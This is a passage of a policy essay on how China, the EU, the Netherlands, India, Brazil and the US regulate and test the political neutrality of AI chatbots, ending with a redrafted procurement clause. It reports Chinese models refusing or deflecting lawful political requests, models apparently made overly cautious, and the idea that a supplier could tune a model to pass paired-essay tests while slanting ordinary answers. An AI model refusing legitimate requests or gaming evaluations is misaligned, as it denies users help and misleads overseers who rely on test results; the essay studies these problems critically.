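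The CAC also checks services after their release. It ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025 and reported afterwards that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive material. As with Chinese social media, the companies do the censoring under the regulator's supervision.

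### Question banks and pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out a test for compliance with the prohibitions. The standard is formally voluntary, but ignoring it would be risky because it is meant to support the filing process. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

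The standard lists 31 risks. It classes eight as violations of socialist values, such as inciting subversion of state power or harming the national image, and nine as kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable advice.

| What the tester checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
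| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Whether training data is free of illegal and "unhealthy" content | None | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% for people, 98% for software |

A developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions, because the permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The ban on harming the national image applies to the answers, so the model has to say acceptable things about China's government.

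The numerical requirements leave the tester a good deal of freedom, even though they look strict. Suppose a model answers every question about subversion badly and all the others well. At least 50 of the 2,000 questions must concern subversion. With only that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and the model would pass with about 97.5%. But the minimum quotas for all 31 risks add up to only 1,130 questions, and whoever compiles the question bank can choose the other 870. If those were all about subversion too, the sample would include about 460 such questions, and the same model would fail with about 54%.

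Companies build their own question banks, but regulators and outside testers can use the same method to build different ones, so a model could pass its maker's test and fail the CAC's. Companies must also update the questions at least monthly and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords at least weekly, which allows the test to cover recent events. The last of the eight political risks is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which is about as open-ended as the "other factors" in GSA's clause.

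It is uncertain how closely companies follow these requirements. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says companies' rush to develop new models is a reason for doubt.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually asking each one 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

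The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology doesn't explain these results well. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect. This suggests that regulation played a role, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Decades of censorship have also left gaps in the Chinese text that models learn from, which may have contributed.

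*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the political element better by changing only the place named in a request. The researchers asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. Kimi, for instance, planned a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers moved the request to China, it refused and pointed to official channels. Four American models showed a weaker form of this pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy.

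The Chinese models' refusals also depended on what the user wanted to do:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organise other people | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

These models refused to organise the government's supporters more often than they refused to write criticism of it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The result also shows a limit of paired-prompt tests. A tester who compared requests to organise for and against the government would find a gap of 12 percentage points, but could miss that the models refused most requests of both kinds.

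The models refused 41.7% of requests for plain criticism, which is still more than that research would predict. Three of the four could tell criticism from organising. They recognised criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may be made overly cautious because refusing too little is worse for developers than refusing too much, but the researchers can't rule out other causes, such as the training data.

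Counting only refusals can understate the control over a model's political content. The models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by recommending official channels or hedging heavily. A buyer who tested such a model only in English and counted only outright refusals would get a misleading picture of how it treats Chinese speakers.

Chinese censorship may also affect models that the CAC doesn't regulate. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English. Chinese state media in their training text is a likely reason.

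*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often when asked about political figures in Russian. Some of these apparent refusals, though, were responses saying that the model didn't know the person.

### Why EU law has no neutrality standard

The European Union regulates the risks that AI poses to elections without defining a politically balanced answer. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its developer intends it to influence an election or the way people vote. The developer of a high-risk system must make it accurate, keep records, allow for human oversight, and examine the training data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. The Act doesn't mention favouring a political party.

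The word "intends" makes it unclear whether this category covers a general chatbot that gives voting advice only when asked. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that researchers think it might. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to society as a whole.

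The Digital Services Act deals more directly with political debate. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess any negative effects they have on civic discourse and elections, reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. X must consider Grok in its assessment because Grok is part of the platform. The law fits stand-alone chatbots less well because legislators wrote it for services that spread or find other people's content.

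A common neutrality standard would be hard to write for 27 countries with different parties and political centres. The Commission could still try to stretch "civic discourse" to cover opinions it dislikes, and a company might give in, as American suppliers might. But the Commission would have to explain the risk it saw, and the company could challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

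Eight days before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat as voting advisers. It gave the chatbots the political views of invented voters and asked which parties suited each voter. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the test used 1,500 voter profiles and that the chatbots had to name three parties for each, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe 200 profiles for every party in parliament. The authority compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that ask users roughly 30 questions and match them with parties.

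The chatbots put either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly. The chatbots also seldom chose D66, a centrist party that went on to win the most votes in the election.

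A test designed for two parties could have missed this fault, because a chatbot that sent half its users to the PVV and half to GroenLinks-PvdA would look balanced on a left–right scale even though it never recommended the parties in between. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that the models chose a seemingly safe party at each end of the spectrum and had trouble telling similar parties apart. If he is right, the distortion did not come from partisan intent.

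The results depend partly on how StemWijzer and Kieskompas interpret the parties' positions, and they apply only to people who ask a chatbot for a recommendation. But the results for profiles that exactly match a party's positions are convincing, since any reasonable method should recommend a party whose views the voter shares completely.

The test had no direct legal consequences. The authority urged companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice and said that systems that give it should meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Before the local elections of March 2026, Dutch media found AI voting aids that listed nonexistent parties. One of them, keus.nl, used Claude. The site's creator took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws, according to an interior ministry memo, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht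 dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026).

The Dutch interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament on 13 March that no authority in the country had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. He wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026) that because the government must stay neutral in elections, it had never tried to influence voting aids. He was considering whether it should now help to keep them reliable and transparent. In the meantime, he advised parties that found mistakes to contact the maker.

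### India's advisory and Brazil's ban

The Indian government intervened after a complaint about a single answer from Gemini. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. It gave more cautious answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi broke Indian law.

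On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to ensure their AI models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. It also required them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" model. Technology entrepreneurs objected, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the rule was not meant for start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking companies to label such models instead. The ministry kept the warning about bias but did not define bias or set a test for it.

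The complaint about Gemini's uneven treatment of the three leaders was fair. But every model is unreliable to some degree, so the permission requirement would have let Modi's government decide, just before a general election, which new chatbots Indians could use.

Brazil's rule is narrower. The country's electoral court approved new restrictions on AI on 2 March 2026, seven months before the presidential election (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Tech Policy Press explains that providers of AI tools must not rank or recommend candidates or parties, express opinions about them or show an electoral preference, even if a user asks for a suggestion. Platforms can be liable if they don't remove illegal content immediately after a notice, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*.

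The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) found in April that chatbots were still telling Brazilians who the best candidate was, despite the ban. According to Courthouse News, the court had long-standing arrangements with social media platforms but none with OpenAI, and didn't expect to have one in time for the election.

Officials can apply a ban on recommending candidates more impartially than a duty to avoid bias, because anyone can see whether a chatbot has named a candidate. Brazil's ban on showing a preference is vaguer. It could cover a chatbot that describes one candidate warmly and another coldly, and the electoral court would have to decide how much difference in tone counts as a preference. The court has a lot of power because it both writes the rules and judges violations, though most of its seven members are judges from the country's highest courts.

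### Exact tests and who can challenge them

| | Who defines acceptable content | Who tests it | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | State bodies under the Communist Party | The company, then the CAC | No release, orders to change the model, fines or closure |
| European Union | Legislators, who define risks but not balance | The company, auditors and the Commission | Orders to reduce the risk, or fines |
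| Netherlands | Nobody, for voting aids | The data protection authority | A public warning |
| India | The technology ministry | The company | Possible penalties under existing law |
| Brazil | The electoral court | Nobody routinely, though the court can act on violations | Removal orders and liability |

China's pass marks protect companies from some arbitrary treatment. A developer whose model scores 93% can point out that the standard requires 90%, while a supplier to the US government may never learn its score. The pass marks don't protect users who disagree with the Party, because harm to the national image counts as a failure, so the test will penalise criticism however carefully the tester chooses the sample.

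Numerical targets probably also make censorship less work for officials, who could never read all the answers that hundreds of services produce. With a target, they can leave the checking to the companies. No study has separated the effect of the targets from that of the Measures or of older censorship, so how much the targets add is unknown.

Whether an exact test limits officials therefore depends on what it measures. Checking whether a chatbot named a candidate, or whether it wrote equally good essays for two parties, requires little judgment about which opinions are acceptable. China's standard sets exact numbers for categories that depend largely on such judgments. An American agency could make the same mistake by requiring a model to avoid "ideological content" in 95% of its answers and letting its own staff decide what is ideological.

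A Chinese company has little chance of contesting those judgments. The courts work under the Party's leadership and cannot strike down a regulation as unconstitutional. The government does listen to companies, as it showed when it softened the 2023 draft, but it changed the procedure and the fines and kept the limits on what a model may say. The Party also lacks an American party's reason for caution, because it doesn't expect to lose power to a rival who might write the next question bank.

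Elsewhere, governments met resistance early. India's permission requirement ended after two weeks without a court ruling. A Dutch minister had to tell parliament publicly that he lacked the power to act, and any new power would require legislation. But these checks work better against explicit demands than vague ones. India's ministry withdrew the plainly drastic permission requirement but kept the instruction not to permit bias, so a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the government still had to guess which answers about Modi it would consider biased.

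## Rules and oversight bodies that could resist partisan use

American officials already have power over the models they buy, so any protection from partisan use has to come from how the government words its rule and who judges compliance. No safeguard prevents partisan use completely. Most slow it or make it easier to see, and a few only give the discretion to someone else.

### Disclosure in place of a viewpoint standard

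A government could require suppliers to disclose how they shape a model's political answers without setting a standard for the answers. The supplier would hand over its system prompt, filters, usage policy and test results, and report any changes. It would break the rule only by hiding or misstating something. This removes much of the danger of vague terms, because an official can check whether a supplier disclosed an instruction without deciding whether it was neutral. Vought's memo already works partly this way.

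Government buyers often ask AI suppliers for little transparency, fairness or accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) found that, in the state AI contracts it analysed from California, Florida and Utah, only 5.3% of provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, while 77% were boilerplate. It proposes that suppliers complete a fact sheet about their AI before they can win or renew a contract.

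Disclosure can miss a great deal, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions or a slant that a model learned from its training text. A supplier could also publish one prompt and run another, so the agency must be able to inspect the prompt in use. Honest disclosure can also help a hostile official, who no longer has to demand internal records to find a guideline to attack. A disclosure rule should therefore bar officials from penalising a supplier for the viewpoint of a policy it discloses.

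### Wording that names no ideology

A rule that names no ideologies prevents one-sided examples from steering enforcement, but GSA's final clause shows that this isn't enough. The rule also has to describe observable conduct, such as writing a better essay for one party than for the other.

A drafter can check a clause for partisan bias by swapping the two sides wherever they appear in it. If the swap changes what a supplier has to do, the clause favours one side. Trump's order fails this check because replacing DEI with "merit" would change which answers about women's pay put a supplier at risk. A requirement to write equally good essays for both sides passes. A lopsided clause can also pass if it names no party. For example, a ban on mentioning the climate unless the user raises it first would remove many more of one side's arguments than the other's.

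The wording can also limit effects on the public by covering only the product the agency receives, which a court would probably require anyway. The agency could then ask for changes to its own system prompt but not to the developer's public model. This would fail if a small supplier could afford only one version, or if an official called the developer about its public chatbot. Requiring officials to put such requests in writing and publish them wouldn't stop the calls, but an unrecorded call would then break the rule, which would be useful evidence for a supplier that later went to court.

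### Tests that outsiders can rerun

An agency that publishes its test method, grader and pass mark before suppliers bid can't choose them afterwards to make a particular company fail. Publishing the questions as well would let suppliers train their models on them, but the agency can keep the questions secret for a while without leaving officials free to change them.

Before bidding starts, the agency publishes a hash of the file of questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one word of the file. After the test, the agency releases the questions, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the agency used the original file. Outsiders can then put the same questions to the same model. Developers retire old versions quickly, so the agency should also publish the answers it graded.

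This stops officials from swapping questions, but they could still have chosen slanted ones to begin with. They would have less control if they drew the questions at random from a large pool written by people of different parties, with the share of each topic fixed in advance. Someone would still have to decide how many questions should be about abortion and how many about trade.

The pass mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose an agency tests a model on 500 pairs of requests and requires even-handed treatment of 90% of them. A model that averages exactly 90% in the long run would score below 90% on nearly half of such tests, because some draws are harder than others. If the pairs are independent, it would score 87% or lower only about 2% of the time. An agency that acts only on scores of 87% or lower will therefore seldom punish a model that meets the standard, though it will also miss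 some that fall slightly short.

### Notice, public comment and expiry

GSA can suspend a model at any time, while the Energy Department must give written notice and time for a correction. The Energy Department's rule is better because officials must state their reasons before the supplier loses any money. The notice works best if it includes the disputed answers, the test results and a description of what would count as a correction.

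Notice didn't protect the public in the boiler example, where the integrator quietly gave in. Publishing every notice and its outcome would at least show outsiders that the chatbot's answers had changed and why. Publishing the complaints that officials dismissed would help expose selective enforcement. If a department received 40 complaints about left-leaning answers and 40 about right-leaning ones, and issued 12 notices for the first group and two for the second, it would have acted on 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. The difference could have an innocent explanation, since many models do lean left, but an auditor would know which decisions to examine.

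Public comment makes it harder to slip a partisan term into a clause, and comments on GSA's drafts led to improvements. But most of the detailed comments came from suppliers and advocacy groups, whose interests differ from those of the people who read a chatbot's answers. GSA also widened its power to suspend models after the last round of comments. An agency should have to explain its main changes, and to ask for comments again if it gives itself a new power.

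An expiry date on a neutrality rule stops a new administration from inheriting the rule and using it against its opponents. The Federation of American Scientists found state AI contracts that run for a decade or more, so a neutrality clause in one could last through several changes of power. Vought's memo has a two-year limit, but the OMB director can extend it alone. A stronger version would expire just before the next inauguration and allow renewal only after public comment. The new administration could still write its own clause within weeks, and the expiry date would also end good rules.

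States often buy together, with one state negotiating a contract that others adopt. Both carefully drafted and partisan clauses could spread quickly that way.

### A choice of models

An agency could buy several models and let its staff choose among them. A slant in one model would then matter less, and an official who wanted to influence the answers would have to pressure several companies. The agency could also offer a setting for how much political context an answer includes.

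Letting people choose among models is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because many models lean the same way, most people keep the default, and those who do choose may pick whichever model agrees with them. A visitor to the Energy Department's website would get only one chatbot. Officials can also take options away, as GSA did when it removed Claude from its service for agencies after Trump's ban.

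### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independence

Somebody has to run these tests and decide the disputes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect that person from the president.

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (National Constitution Center). Trump's letters cited none of these grounds. They called the commissioners' service "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities" (DLA Piper, 2026). Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld this limit on removal.

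On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* six to three and held that the limits on firing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, as described in Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). The reasoning also covers the heads of other agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. In a separate case the Court did not let Trump fire a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but a new AI commission would struggle to claim the same special status.

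The ruling was about removal, so Congress can apparently still require a commission to include members of both parties. That requirement is now much weaker, because a president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The FTC usually has three commissioners from the president's party and two from the other, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. When the Court let Slaughter's removal stand temporarily in September 2025, Justice Kagan warned that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence". The FTC proposed its policy on AI accuracy the month after the final ruling, without either of the Democrats Trump had fired.

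Judges keep their protection from being fired by the president, and so does the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The two rulings leave Congress to choose between an agency that can suspend a chatbot but whose leaders the president can fire, and an auditor whom the president can't fire but who can only investigate and advise, not order the agency to stop.

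### Who could judge compliance

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who can remove them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agency | The president, usually with Senate approval | The president | Congress |
| Inspector general of a large agency | The president, with Senate approval | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Congress |
| GAO | The president, with Senate approval, for 15 years | Congress | Congress |
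| Federal Election Commission | The president, with Senate approval, and at most three of six members from one party | The president, in practice | Congress |
| Ofcom (United Kingdom) | Ministers choose the chair and other outside board members | Ministers, on limited grounds | Mainly fees from the industries it regulates |
| Private auditor | Its owners, though the audited company usually hires it | The audited company can decline to rehire it | Usually the audited company |
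| Citizen panel | The organiser, ideally by lottery | Nobody, since it disbands after its task | Whoever commissions it |

A purchasing agency knows its own needs and can act quickly. But its officials might want to use the neutrality rule against a company, so the agency shouldn't be the only judge of compliance.

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both Congress and the agency's head. Inspectors can demand documents, so they could examine a secret test or compare the complaints that officials pursued with those they ignored. In 2013 the inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service had singled out applications for tax-exempt status by looking for names such as "Tea Party". The agency had enforced an even-handed rule selectively, and outsiders could hardly have proved it without the files. A second report in 2017 found that the agency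 had also used terms associated with the left, such as "Progressive". The first inquiry had looked mainly at one side, so an investigation's scope matters as much as the investigator's independence.

Inspectors general have little protection from being fired. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors.

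GAO is safer from the president. A company that loses a contract can also ask it to review the decision, which it normally does within 100 days. A bidder could complain, for example, that an agency had marked its model down under a political test that the request for bids never mentioned. In the 2024 fiscal year, companies that filed bid protests got some relief in 52% of cases, often because the agency corrected the problem itself. But GAO doesn't normally review how an agency manages a contract after signing it, so it couldn't help a supplier whose chatbot GSA had suspended. Its budget also depends on Congress. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting it by about half, although Congress kept it roughly level.

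The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of party balance. Most decisions need four votes, so three members of one party can't punish anyone unless another commissioner agrees. This protection would be useful for a neutrality rule, since the main fear is punishment by one side. But the same requirement can leave the commission deadlocked. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, calculated that deadlocks rose from 2.9% of important enforcement votes in 2006 to 30% in 2016. In June 2023 the commission split three to three on whether even to ask for comments on a proposed rule about deepfakes in campaign advertising, though it reversed that decision two months later.

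The commission can also lose its ability to decide cases. Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner in February 2025, others left, and from 1 May the commission had too few members for a quorum. It still lacked one at the start of 2026.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has the most experience of applying a neutrality standard. It requires broadcasters to treat news and political controversies with "due impartiality". "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters needn't give every view equal time. A programme can report that the climate is warming without giving half its time to someone who denies it. This standard is close to the expert-consensus meaning of neutrality, but it leaves much to the regulator's judgement.

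Ofcom publishes its reasons, and broadcasters can challenge them in court. It fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 in 2019 for breaches in seven programmes, and the courts upheld its decisions. In February 2025 the High Court ruled against Ofcom in a case about politicians presenting programmes on GB News, a right-leaning channel. Politics can still influence Ofcom through appointments. When an interview panel rejected the former newspaper editor Paul Dacre for chair, ministers restarted the competition and let him reapply, though he eventually withdrew. In the United States, Ofcom's powers over private speech would probably be unconstitutional, but its practice of publishing reasoned decisions would suit a purchasing agency.

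Private auditors can offer technical skill that most agencies lack, but they have a reason to be lenient if the company under review chooses and pays them. Companies may also ignore an audit requirement. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports on the websites of only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covered, and the law's loose definitions let employers decide that for themselves. A similar rule for political slant would need to define clearly which products it covered.

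A citizen panel would assess answers directly, as the people in Stray and colleagues' study did. If the organiser draws members by lottery and counts each party equally, no official can choose a panel for its opinions. The panel has to be fairly large to be reliable. If about 70% of each party approves of a set of answers, and 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats each give one verdict, the measured gap between the parties could be off by about nine percentage points either way. Reducing that error to five points would take about 645 people from each party.

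Panels that need agreement across party lines are weak on disputed facts. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, shows a correction only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group critical of X, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election that had accurate user-written notes, and found that X hadn't shown the notes to all users on 74% of the posts. Such a panel is therefore better suited to judging whether an answer about abortion treats both sides fairly than to judging who won an election.

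The work would be better divided among these bodies than given to any one of them. An outside tester could run a published test, a mixed panel could help choose the topics, and an inspector general could review how the agency used the results. Disputes could go to a board of contract appeals or a court. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need several people to cooperate. However, the arrangement would be too expensive for small purchases unless agencies shared the results.

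### Reviews before release and the White House accord

The federal government is now building a different kind of oversight, mainly for dangerous capabilities. This oversight could threaten neutrality if officials also used it to influence how AI models answer political questions.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The final text allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in a draft that Politico published in May. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing the stricter version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026), as did the Democratic senator Mark Warner, though he also criticized it.

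The aims listed in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) include securing computer systems, protecting intellectual property and developing American AI capabilities, but not political balance. However, reviewers who have a model for 30 days to test its hacking ability can also test its political views. A developer is allowed to refuse the review, though one that wants federal contracts might hesitate to. The government could reduce the risk of partisan use by letting reviewers report only on a published list of dangers and requiring them to record every change they request.

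The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of six companies signed it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company is to set up four layers of control: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

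In early December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

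There is no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

The companies pick the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to leave out a major risk, or review controls it had helped design. These gaps are real, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements. She suggests minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and reports that state what the auditor left out.

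One advantage of company control for political neutrality is that an official can't directly appoint a friendly auditor to find a rival's model biased. But officials still have influence. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. A company under pressure from either man might choose an auditor it expected him to like.

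The accord as Mascellino describes it doesn't mention political content. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, models that break into other systems, and "alignment", which usually means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Trump's 2025 order already calls DEI a threat to reliable AI, so an official could argue that a model that brings up systemic racism without being asked is misaligned and that an auditor should report it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord leaves open turning its measures into law. Either the standards or a law could add political content later. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had proposed this.

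Auditors could help protect neutrality without judging any opinions. To prevent unauthorised changes like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025, an auditor could check who can change a prompt, whether a second person has to approve the change and whether the company keeps a record of it. Those checks would be the same whether an instruction helped Republicans or Democrats.

### A redrafted clause

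The Energy Department's neutrality clause would benefit most from these safeguards, because it covers unintended slant and any "viewpoint", including false ones. The department could replace its neutrality terms with the following:

1. This clause covers only the system delivered to the Department. The Department will not ask the Contractor to change a product that it offers to others.
2. The Contractor will disclose the system's prompt, filters and usage policy and the results of every test for political slant that it has run on the delivered version. It will report changes within seven days. The Department will publish this information, except for details that would help an attacker, and will not penalise the Contractor for the viewpoint of a disclosed policy.
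3. The system will answer factual questions accurately. An accurate and relevant answer does not breach this clause, whichever party it helps.
4. When two requests differ only in the political side they take, the system will help equally well with both.
5. The Department will test compliance with paragraph 4 on 500 pairs of requests, drawn at random from a pool written by equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Before inviting bids, it will publish the grading method, the share of each topic and a hash of the pool. It will publish the pairs and answers within 30 days of the test.
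6. If the system treats 87% of the pairs or fewer even-handedly, or repeatedly gives inaccurate answers, the Department will send the Contractor written notice and the evidence. The Contractor will have 60 days to correct the problem. During that time, the Department will not suspend the system or withhold payment under this clause.
7. If the Contractor disputes a test result, an outside tester will repeat the test with new pairs. The two sides will choose the tester by striking names in turn from a public list until one remains, and will share the cost.
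8. If the problem continues after 60 days, the Department may end the order. Only the disclosures in paragraph 2 are material to payment.
9. Every three months, the Department will publish all complaints, notices and outcomes, including complaints it dismissed, and all requests by officials to change the system's answers.
10. This clause expires on 19 January 2029. The Department may renew it only after public comment.

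Under this clause, the complaint about the boiler chatbot would probably fail, because the statement that burning gas contributes to global warming is accurate and relevant to someone choosing a heating system. An officer who disagreed would have to say so in a notice that the department would publish, and might have to defend that view before a board of contract appeals. The integrator could still delete the sentence because that was easier than arguing, but the public would know that an official had asked for the change.

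Paragraph 3 still depends on someone judging what is accurate and relevant. Independents would get a third of the places in the pool of questions, and smaller parties would get none of their own. The xAI results from 2025 suggest that a supplier could learn to do well on paired essays while slanting its answers to ordinary questions. The department would need to change the types of request occasionally, and each change would restart the argument about what to test.

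The clause also leaves intact the government's ordinary right to end a contract for its own convenience. The department could use that right the day after a model passed the test, without accusing the supplier of anything. Congress could require a written reason for ending an AI contract this way, but an official could usually find one, such as cost. A supplier that sued for retaliation would at least have a published test result and a record of what officials had asked it to change.
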